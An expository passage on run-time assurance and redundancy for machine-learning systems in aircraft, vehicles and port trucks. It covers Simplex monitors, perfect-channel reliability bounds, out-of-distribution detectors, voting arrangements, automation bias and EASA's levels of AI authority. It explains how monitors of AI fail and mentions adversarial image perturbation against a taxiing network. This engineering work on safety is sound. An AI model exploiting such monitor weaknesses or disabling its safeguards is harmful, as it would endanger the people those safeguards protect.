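Some designs use a filter that adjusts the network's command instead of switching controllers. If the network commands a 20-degree bank and the safe limit is 15, the filter commands 15. Others do not require the backup to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. They proved that F-16s flying in a group under neural-network control would not collide with each other, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends entirely on the checks and the aircraft model they use.

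### The point at which the monitor must switch

A monitor that waits until the system breaks a rule usually acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

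Suppose the port truck is heading for the edge of a quay at 40 km/h, and the monitor measures its position from markers in the ground. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The truck brakes as in the earlier example, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on dry ground. The monitor and the switch each add a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, for a total of up to 0.7 seconds. The table adds one complication at a time.

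| What the calculation includes | Distance from the edge at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 15.4 m |
| The 0.7-second delay | 23.2 m |
| A possible error of 1 m in the measured position | 24.2 m |
| Acceleration of 2 m/s² during the delay, if the network orders full power | 28.8 m |
| Wet ground, which halves the braking | 48.4 m |

An engineer who considered only the brakes would set the boundary at less than a third of the distance the truck might need. Setting it at 48.4 meters every day would often stop the truck when it was in no danger, and unnecessary stops can create hazards. At 20 km/h, the wet-ground distance falls to about 17.5 meters.

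The boundary depends on the backup as well as the hazard, because better brakes would let the monitor wait longer before switching. For machines with more complicated movements, engineers may not be able to write the boundary as a formula. The monitor can instead repeatedly calculate the path the machine would follow if the backup took over now, and switch before that path would cross a limit. Both methods rely on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Worn brakes, for example, could make every distance in the table too short.

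### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US military's F-16 fighters carry a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that guards against the pilot's errors. Auto GCAS follows steps like those that Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* sets out for NASA's research on such systems: predict the escape path, predict the threat, decide whether evasion is necessary, and evade.

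Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover. Both safeguards required the pilot to respond, so neither could help while he was unconscious. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average descent rate of at least 900 feet a second, three more seconds would have used up most or all of the remaining height.

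One recovery doesn't establish how often the system would fail to act. Ground collision suits a monitor because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft can measure its own position and speed without recognizing anything in an image. The same system would protect an F-16 flown by a neural network, provided that the network could not disable it.

NASA has also tested run-time assurance on drones for use in cities. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot and either acted automatically or left the response to a pilot.

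### A learned taxiing function

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, built monitors around a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground by estimating the position of the runway or taxiway centerline from camera images. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that the main requirement for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that does the same job, was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

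Three conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft has strayed:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from its GPS velocity. The system normally prefers this estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and takes over only if neither of the others is working.

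A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then orders normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. The slower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct its estimate, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop on the runway for every brief error. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proof that the components meet those specifications.

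To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the demonstrations Cofer presents, but he gives no failure rates. The tests show that the monitors can catch a network with an obvious weakness, but they don't measure how often the monitors would miss a rarer error.

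The three monitors are also not fully independent. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 meters per second grows to a position error of 1.5 meters in 15 seconds, so the system uses the vision monitor to correct the GPS position. If the vision monitor misidentifies another painted line as the centerline, this correction can introduce the same error into the GPS monitor. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so it can also contain the error. A reviewer should therefore count the three as one monitor for that error.

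The company later applied the design to collision avoidance between aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a neural-network planner, a conventional backup planner, and a selector that predicts where each plan would take the aircraft relative to the other one. A separate mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The selector is meant to reject such a plan, but it needs the other aircraft's position, which the demonstration got from that aircraft's own radio broadcasts. The network and the selector could therefore both fail if the other aircraft wasn't broadcasting.

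More recent work deals with deliberate attacks. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated taxiing aircraft while an attacker slightly altered the camera images. The filter calculates every position the aircraft could be in and chooses steering that is safe for all of them. In the reported example, the aircraft stayed on the runway with the filter and left it without. The filter needed about 0.03 seconds per step, which is fast enough for taxiing. However, an attack stronger than the filter allows for could put the aircraft outside the calculated positions.

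### Which failures dominate

A monitored system causes harm if the AI makes a hazardous error and the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it but the switch or backup fails:

hazard rate = E × [m + (1 − m) × f]

E is the rate of hazardous AI errors, m is the fraction of those errors that the monitor misses or detects too late, and f is the chance that the switch or backup fails when needed. The numbers in the table are invented.

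| Design | E, per hour | m | f | Hazard rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Switch and backup ten times better | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AI ten times better | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor 100 times better | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor 10,000 times better | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

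At the starting point, errors the monitor misses cause 99% of the harm, so a much better backup makes almost no difference until the monitor misses very little. In the last row, failures of the switch and backup cause 99% of the harm, and improving the monitor further would do little to reduce it.

The monitor, switch and backup all have to work, so together they count as one safeguard, not three. They also need regular tests, because a rarely used backup can fail unnoticed, as can the valve in the hidden failure that the FAA's aircraft rule addresses.

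The value of m is the hardest to establish because, as with a second detector, engineers have to measure it on the AI's own errors, which are rare if the AI is good. Improving the AI can even raise m if the remaining errors are the difficult ones.

### A channel that might be perfect

If the monitor is simple enough, engineers can avoid measuring how far its errors overlap with the AI's. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them helped to assess the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor.

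Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system had no faults, but the secondary system was so simple that it might have had none. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it would never suffer a critical failure however long it ran, even if it doesn't meet every detail of its specification.

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The probability that A fails on a random demand is p(A), and the probability that B is imperfect is p(B). The reasoning then has three steps:

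1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so A must fail and B must be imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on that demand. Assuming that it always fails when A does can only overstate the risk.
3. Whether B contains a fault was settled when engineers built it. A's failure on one random demand doesn't change that, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

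If assessors put the chance that Sizewell's secondary system contained a design fault at 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the two systems would fail together on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands.

Eckhardt and Lee objected to multiplying failure rates because some demands are difficult for every channel. That objection doesn't apply here, because a difficult demand can't introduce a fault into a channel that has none.

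Suppose an AI fails on 1 in 100 demands. If a second learned model misses 30% of the first one's errors, as in the earlier example of two detectors, the pair fails on 3 in 1,000. If the second channel is instead a simple monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the upper bound on the pair's failure probability is 1 in 100,000. Evidence for the design with a simple monitor is also easier to collect, because engineers can study each channel separately. They can test the AI to estimate p(A), and use formal proof, inspection and testing to support a low p(B). With two complex channels, they would have to measure how often both fail together.

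The 1 in 1,000 figure is a degree of belief about one design, not the share of errors that the monitor misses. Every vehicle in a fleet may carry that design, and any fault in it would then be present in all of them.

The bound also rests on several assumptions:

- Either channel can put the system into a safe state by itself. This suits a reactor or a port truck better than an aircraft in flight.
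- The assessors have identified the right critical properties. If they chose the wrong temperature limit, a channel that enforced it flawlessly would still be imperfect.
- Little else connects the channels. A complicated switch would need its own assessment.
- Engineers account for hardware failures separately.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to flaws in the requirements themselves, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Proving that a monitor's code matches its specification therefore addresses the less common problem.

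Assessors also don't know p(A) and p(B) exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose they think the hazard analysis is equally likely to have been good or bad. If it was good, p(A) is 1 in 10,000 and p(B) is 1 in 1,000. If it was bad, p(A) is 1 in 100 and p(B) is 1 in 10. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.6 in 10,000, but the average of the two products is about 5 in 10,000, nearly twice as high. Under assumptions they consider plausible, Littlewood and Rushby show that assessors can allow for this by estimating just three quantities. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) examines the problem further. The problem remains in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a simple channel that is only nearly perfect.

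### A missed pedestrian

A monitor is perfect only if everything it relies on is also perfect, including the design of its sensors. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm to remove false spikes from angle-of-attack data. Airbus used diverse software elsewhere in the flight controls, but this part had no diverse backup.

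For AI systems, the problem is usually perception. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if engineers can assure a guard that uses no AI to perceive or act. A drone restricted to permitted airspace meets this condition, because conventional navigation can show whether the drone is inside. So does a robot restricted to a virtual cage. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track so that it doesn't have to recognize other traffic.

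A self-driving car on a city street is different because its guard relies on the AI's model of the car's surroundings. Engineers can prove that the guard correctly checks whether the planned path avoids every object in that model. But if the AI leaves a pedestrian out of the model, the guard approves the path as if the pedestrian weren't there, so m in the formula above is 1 for that error.

A guard that relies on the AI's predictions can fail even when the AI detects a person. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, the system's classification of her changed several times, between a vehicle, an unknown object, a bicycle and "other". As a result, it never established where she was going. A guard that relied on its predictions of her movement would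 not have detected the coming collision.

One remedy is a conventional emergency brake that responds to any object ahead without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that current brakes of this kind cover only some accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. Cars can also do harm without hitting anything. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

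The alternative is a second perception system that uses different algorithms or sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex from control to perception in this way, and lets the learned and safety channels exchange more information than earlier designs. This could reduce unnecessary interventions, but a reviewer would have to check that a wrong message from the learned channel can't make the safety channel ignore an object. If the safety channel also needs a learned model, the Littlewood-Rushby bound no longer helps, and engineers have to measure how much the two channels' errors overlap.

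### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the network's training data. If a network used for aircraft taxiing was trained only on images of dry runways, the detector should raise an alarm when it snows. This seems to solve the perception problem, because the detector can flag that the network may be unreliable without identifying what is in the image.

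However, a network can handle an unfamiliar image, such as one with snow, correctly and make a mistake on an ordinary sunny one. Many detectors are also learned, or use signals from the network they are supposed to check. For example, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates a runway and estimates its own uncertainty. Engineers can adjust such estimates until they match the errors in a set of test images, but the match may not hold in weather that the set left out.

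Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured how well a related guard worked on TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They extracted rules from the network that link patterns of activity in its neurons to large errors. If an image produces such a pattern, the system rejects it and takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system stops or enters a safe state. The table shows the results for 11,108 images, with the network's answers sorted into a few ranges of position and heading. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies.

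| Estimate | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on the 82% that passed | Share of wrong answers that the guard rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 62.4% | 65.8% | About 25% |
| Heading | 70.0% | 76.0% | About 34% |

The guard therefore let through about three-quarters of the wrong positions, and nearly half of the images it rejected had a correct position. Most of these errors would not have taken the aircraft off the taxiway, so 75% is not the value of m for a real hazard. The guard lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, but Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that conditions would stay the same as in their images, and an out-of-distribution detector is meant to test that assumption.

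Perception systems that check themselves by prediction have a similar weakness. They predict what the sensors will detect next and treat a large mismatch as a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can't distinguish white trucks from clouds. It neither detects nor predicts a truck, so no mismatch triggers a warning before the car hits one.

Engineers should therefore count a learned detector as part of the AI, not as a separate safeguard, unless they have measured how many of the network's dangerous errors it catches. The detector can still be useful in a less critical role. In Cofer's taxiing system, the confidence monitor helped the aircraft resume after a slowdown or halt, while the conventional monitors determined whether it had strayed.

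### How far to trust the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some use of AI in protection systems, and describe a range of positions on how much credit a safety argument should give it. At one end, the argument gives the AI no credit and relies on conventional guards. At the other, it gives full credit to AI that developers have trained and tested carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay near the no-credit end, and compare several arrangements for a vehicle.

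| Protection around the AI | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| None | Not assured |
| A guard that checks actions against the AI's own model of the surroundings | Not assured, even if the guard's code is correct |
| The same guard, with different perception systems contributing to one model | Weakly assured |
| A conventional backup guard that doesn't use the AI's model | Assured, if it covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
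| Different perception systems, an action guard and a conventional backup | Assured, with fewer interventions by the backup |

The last arrangement resembles a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects deviations, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. In a car, the AI layers would handle most problems smoothly. If the main system classified an obstruction as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, a second AI system might treat it as an unknown object and change lanes. If neither reacted, the conventional backup would brake hard.

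Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the second AI system only to keep emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. Suppose the main system alone would lead to hard braking once every 100 hours, and the second system prevents nine in ten of those events, a claim modest enough for ordinary testing to support. The backup then brakes hard once every 1,000 hours. If the second system prevents only half of the events, the backup brakes hard once every 200 hours, but it still stops the car.

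This division of trust is sensible if the backup can stop the car, but a backup that works in some conditions may be inadequate in others. The port truck's scanner, for example, would not be an adequate backup at 40 km/h. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. A detector would choose between them. They think the detector could be simple enough to work without AI, or with AI that engineers can credibly trust, but a wrong choice would leave the car with a guard unsuited to the conditions.

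## When another safeguard lowers safety

Anything engineers add to a system for safety can itself go wrong, including a detector that chooses between a car's safeguards. An extra safeguard can stop a machine unnecessarily, cause an accident, or encourage people to take more risks. How much it helps depends partly on how the system combines its signal with those from the other safeguards.

### Voting arrangements

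A one-out-of-two system acts if either of its two channels signals that action is needed. A two-out-of-two system acts only if both channels do, and a two-out-of-three system acts if any two of its three channels do. Engineers call it a false trip when the system acts but there is no danger.

Suppose each channel suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate of d per year and false trips at a rate of s per year, and technicians test it every T years. A hidden failure lasts T/2 on average before a test finds it, so a single channel is broken about dT/2 of the time. The chance that two independent channels have both failed by time t after a test is about (dt)², which averages (dT)²/3 between tests. A two-out-of-three system fails when any two of its channels have failed, and it has three such pairs, so its average chance of failure is about three times as high.

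The opposite is true of false trips. In one-out-of-two, either channel can stop the machine, so their false-trip rates add up. In two-out-of-two, both channels must trip falsely, the second before anyone repairs the first, which gives a rate of about 2s × s × T/2, or s²T.

PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, gives an example equivalent to d = 0.02, s = 0.01 and yearly testing. Its formulas ignore common-cause failures, so it presents them only to explain the arrangements. The table adds a column for channels that share a tenth of their dangerous failures.

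| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act | Example | Example with shared failures | False trips per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | dT/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | s | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | (dT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 2s | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | dT | 0.02 | About 0.02 | s²T | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | (dT)² | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 3s²T | 0.0003 |

The shared-failure figure for one-out-of-two uses an approximation from *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025). The pair's chance of failing to act is about 4q²/3 + βq, where q is a single channel's chance of failing to act and β is the beta factor. The IEC 61508 formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) add the same common-cause term to one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three. Two-out-of-three fails to act three times as often as one-out-of-two when common causes are left out, but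 only about a quarter more often when they are included, and it still has far fewer false trips.

### What a false trip costs

A factory press can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, so one-out-of-two suits its shutdown interlock. But switching off an aircraft's flight controls by mistake could cause a crash. With three channels and a majority vote, two healthy channels can overrule a faulty one and keep the controls working. If only two remain and they disagree, the aircraft has to switch the function off, as the 737 MAX now does with MCAS.

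The table's figures imply that if the danger arises once in ten years, two-out-of-three leads to about 2.7 more accidents per 100,000 years than one-out-of-two, because it is slightly more likely to fail to act when needed. But it avoids about 1,970 false trips in the same period. Two-out-of-three is therefore safer if more than about one false trip in 700 causes an equally bad accident.

*Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, warns that false trips also give workers a reason to tamper with safety equipment. An interlock that someone has taped open no longer protects anyone. ZVEI proposes letting some two-channel machines run for a limited time after one channel fails, for example to finish the current machining step, if the remaining protection is still sufficient. The machine must first evaluate the fault, which adds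 another function that has to work.

### Sagan's case against extra safeguards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. His argument applies to machines as well as people.

His engineering example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, is the number of engines on an airliner. He assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a small chance p of failing, a single-engine aircraft loses all power with probability p. With two engines, the chance is about 0.8p (2 × 0.4p). With three, it is about 1.2p, which is worse than with one.

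*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses a milder version. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and any one working engine is enough to fly. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing used the same kind of analysis to conclude that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with more.

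In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thinks Sagan overstated the dangers of redundancy. He distinguishes failures with a common external cause from failures that spread from one part to another. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Indonesia, although the crew later restarted them. Four engines gave no more protection against the ash than two would have, but they didn't make the ash more dangerous. In 1989, by contrast, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and cut all three hydraulic systems. Every extra engine adds another possible source of that kind of accident.

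For guards, the equivalent danger is an insider, since each new recruit might help attackers. But Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can protect itself better against insiders, for example by never leaving one person alone with a critical task. One traitor could be decisive among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty.

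### Shirking and riskier behavior

Guards, unlike relays, may relax because they believe another guard will deal with any problem. Sagan calls this social shirking. In his model, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84%, and is useless with six.

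Bunn shows that this result depends heavily on the assumption that each new guard subtracts from everyone's effectiveness. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%. Bunn knew of no public data showing which curve is right. The possibility of shirking is therefore a good reason to test a team, but Sagan's model can't show how many people are too many.

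People may also take more risk because of the added protection. Sagan cites the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might affect the seals, and four senior managers at the manufacturer first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the second O-ring would seal if the first did not. The cold had stiffened both, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew.

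The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision to NASA's gradual acceptance of seal damage as normal. The two explanations are compatible, and the managers' own accounts support Sagan's view that the backup influenced the decision. But the backup made the launch seem safer only because the managers assumed cold would not affect both rings, so the case also involves a common cause of failure.

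Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer model to simulate Sagan's ideas about guards. In the simulation, insiders could make security fall as more guards were added. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, but overconfidence alone did not make extra guards counterproductive. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how real guards behave.

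### Complexity and unknown independence

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and failures spread faster than operators can understand them. Adding safety devices to such systems creates more interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

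*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts this criticism of redundancy but rejects Perrow's conclusion that some systems can't be made safe. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material or simplify the design. They can limit the harm without predicting its cause, as lifeboats do. At the port described earlier, keeping people out of the trucks' lanes might protect them better than a third detector would.

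Redundant parts also need something to manage them. A second engine can lower safety if one engine is faulty and the crew shuts down the good one, as happened before a British Midland 737 crashed near Kegworth, England, in 1989. Making the managing device redundant doesn't solve the problem, because something must then choose between the devices. Designers also have to predict how a part will fail. The Boeing 777's designers expected a failed accelerometer to produce no voltage, but on a flight from Perth, Australia, in 2005, one produced a high voltage that the computer mishandled, and the plane pitched up.

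Downer doubts that engineers can ever establish that parts fail independently. Testing can't show this, as Butler and Finelli also argued. Making the parts different isn't enough either, because engineers must first decide which differences matter. Two engines of different designs can both fail if both designers planned for four-pound birds and the aircraft meets a flock of 20-pound swans.

Some claims of independence are still stronger than others. Mechanics once left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011. Airlines flying twin-engine aircraft across oceans must now use different people for the same job on each engine, which removes one shared cause of failure. Engineers can know they have removed a particular cause even when they don't know whether others remain.

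### What aviation's safety record proves

Neither Sagan nor Downer claims that redundancy usually makes things worse. That claim would be hard to reconcile with the record of airliners, which depend on redundancy throughout and are very safe. The same record is weaker evidence that anyone can calculate the benefit of one more safeguard.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) asks why people can know the reliability of jetliners but not of nuclear reactors. Downer accepts that airliners generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict. He attributes the accuracy of their predictions mainly to experience, because regulators have long records of earlier aircraft and require new designs to resemble them closely.

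We can test Downer's explanation on parts of an aircraft that lack a long record. If calculation alone were enough, new functions should be as predictable as old ones. MCAS was a new function, and Boeing badly misjudged both its effects and the pilots' response. A single case can't prove Downer right, and MCAS also lacked redundant sensors, but the case shows that the industry's overall record did not carry over to an unfamiliar function.

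Service experience can also confirm a very low failure rate if a design stays the same for long enough. A fleet flying 10 million hours a year would log a billion hours in a century, and several similar fleets together would reach that total sooner. Developers who retrain a neural network every few months start a new service record each time, so aviation's history gives their calculations little support.

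### The person as a safeguard

A person can deal with failures that no designer foresaw. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew and controllers improvised repairs that brought it home. But Downer notes that watching a stable system for very rare failures requires people to tolerate an unrealistic amount of boredom and gives them little practice for an emergency. A human safety driver did not prevent a self-driving Uber car from killing a pedestrian in 2018.

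He also describes how relying on a person can make a safety calculation look more complete than it is. If a pilot chooses between two redundant systems, regulators assess the pilot separately from the aircraft. The hardware calculation then leaves out the risk of switching to the wrong system, although nobody has shown how often the pilot chooses correctly.

Experiments give a rough idea of how much protection a system loses when people rely on automation. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges but no aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

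Professionals make similar mistakes with AI advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Training doesn't necessarily solve this. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from those three cases, their scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

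These trials were short, and the medical ones contained many wrong suggestions. An operator whose AI errs once in 10,000 missions has much less reason to stay suspicious, and so could perform worse than the trial participants did. A reviewer who has more time, or must record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, might do better.

A person should earn credit against an AI's errors only if all of these conditions hold:

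- The person has information about the danger that doesn't come from the AI.
- There is enough time to notice the problem, decide and act.
- The person has the authority to stop the system and no penalty for stopping it unnecessarily.
- Tests with realistic AI errors show how often people catch them.

A person who meets these conditions and catches 59% of the AI's errors reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.4. If operators miss 6 of 60 planted errors, the measured reduction is tenfold, but with 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as about 19%, which supports only a fivefold reduction. People are also more alert in a test, as Bunn points out about mock attacks on nuclear plants, where the guards know when the exercise will take place. A factor of ten is therefore a sensible upper limit for one supervisor in most systems, and a second supervisor who sees the first one's decision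 should not count as another factor of ten.

### A rule for when to stop

The benefits and costs of an extra safeguard fit into one comparison. Suppose a danger arises D times a year, and all n existing safeguards fail together with probability qₙ. The expected number of accidents is D × qₙ per year. With one more safeguard, it becomes:

(D + E) × qₙ₊₁ + F × h + A

E is the number of extra dangerous situations each year because people take more risks. F is the number of extra false trips, h is the chance that a false trip causes an equally bad accident, and A is the rate of accidents that the new safeguard starts itself. Engineers should add the safeguard only if the new total is lower, which means:

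D × (qₙ − qₙ₊₁) > E × qₙ₊₁ + F × h + A

If people share the task, qₙ₊₁ must account for any shirking. Engineers rarely know the terms on the right-hand side accurately, but they can calculate how large those terms would have to be to cancel the benefit.

Take the one-out-of-two system from the table, with a tenth of its dangerous failures shared, and suppose the danger arises once a year. Adding a third channel that can also act alone gives a one-out-of-three arrangement. In the beta-factor model, the shared causes disable it too:

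Two channels: 0.00013 + 0.001 = 0.00113

Three channels: 0.000002 + 0.001 = 0.001002

The third channel prevents about 1.3 accidents in 10,000 years, while about 10 still happen. It also adds one false trip per century, so the benefit disappears if about one false trip in 75 causes an equally bad accident. Without any false trips, the benefit still disappears if people respond to the extra protection by creating 13% more dangerous situations. If all failures were independent, dangerous situations would have to become about 67 times as common to cancel the benefit.

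Halving the shared failures would prevent about 5 accidents in 10,000 years, nearly four times as many as the third channel would. Engineers should therefore look first for a different power supply, sensor or way of stopping the machine.

The beta-factor model may underestimate the benefit of a third channel, because some causes disable two channels but not three. In *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, Harden (2017) used common-cause data from nuclear plants to estimate the benefit of adding identical communication lines to a spacecraft, assuming that a single line fails once in 1,000 missions.

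| Lines | Chance that all fail | Chance if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 24,300 | 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 1 in 39,700 | 1 in a trillion |
| 8 | 1 in 233,200 | 1 in 10²⁴ |

The third line reduces the remaining risk by about 41%. Going from four lines to eight cuts the remaining risk almost sixfold, which might be worthwhile if the lines were light and a failure could kill the crew. Harden concludes that lines beyond the fourth bring only slight gains because he measures each gain against the risk with a single line. His estimate leaves out the connectors and electronics that extra lines would need, and any accidents those might cause.

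The pessimistic model is usually closer to the truth for copies of one neural network, because they share their errors. A third channel may still be worth having if engineers change the vote to two-out-of-three. In the example, this would slightly raise the risk of failing to act, from 0.0011 to 0.0014, but would reduce false trips from one in 50 years to about one in 3,000 years. If the channels also shared a tenth of their false trips, the rate would be about one in 800 years.

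## Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in Europe. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it advises makers who duplicate a function to check, for example, that the two machine-learning components' errors are uncorrelated before counting them as redundant. EASA can apply this guidance to individual certification projects while it prepares formal rules. The paper sets no minimum number of safeguards. It grades an AI application by how much authority a person keeps and, separately, by how much harm a failure could do.

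### Authority and severity

The 2024 scale has three levels, each with two parts. Some of the examples below are EASA's own.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, using information from the AI | Display that highlights nearby aircraft |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing an action | Tool that ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | The AI can act, and the person can override it at any time | Assistant that sets up the airplane for landing |
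| 2B | The same, but the AI and the person also share tasks and reassign them during the flight | Virtual copilot |
| 3A | The AI, while a person steps in only when safety requires it | Drone fleet with one remote supervisor |
| 3B | The AI alone | Drone with no supervisor |

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision.

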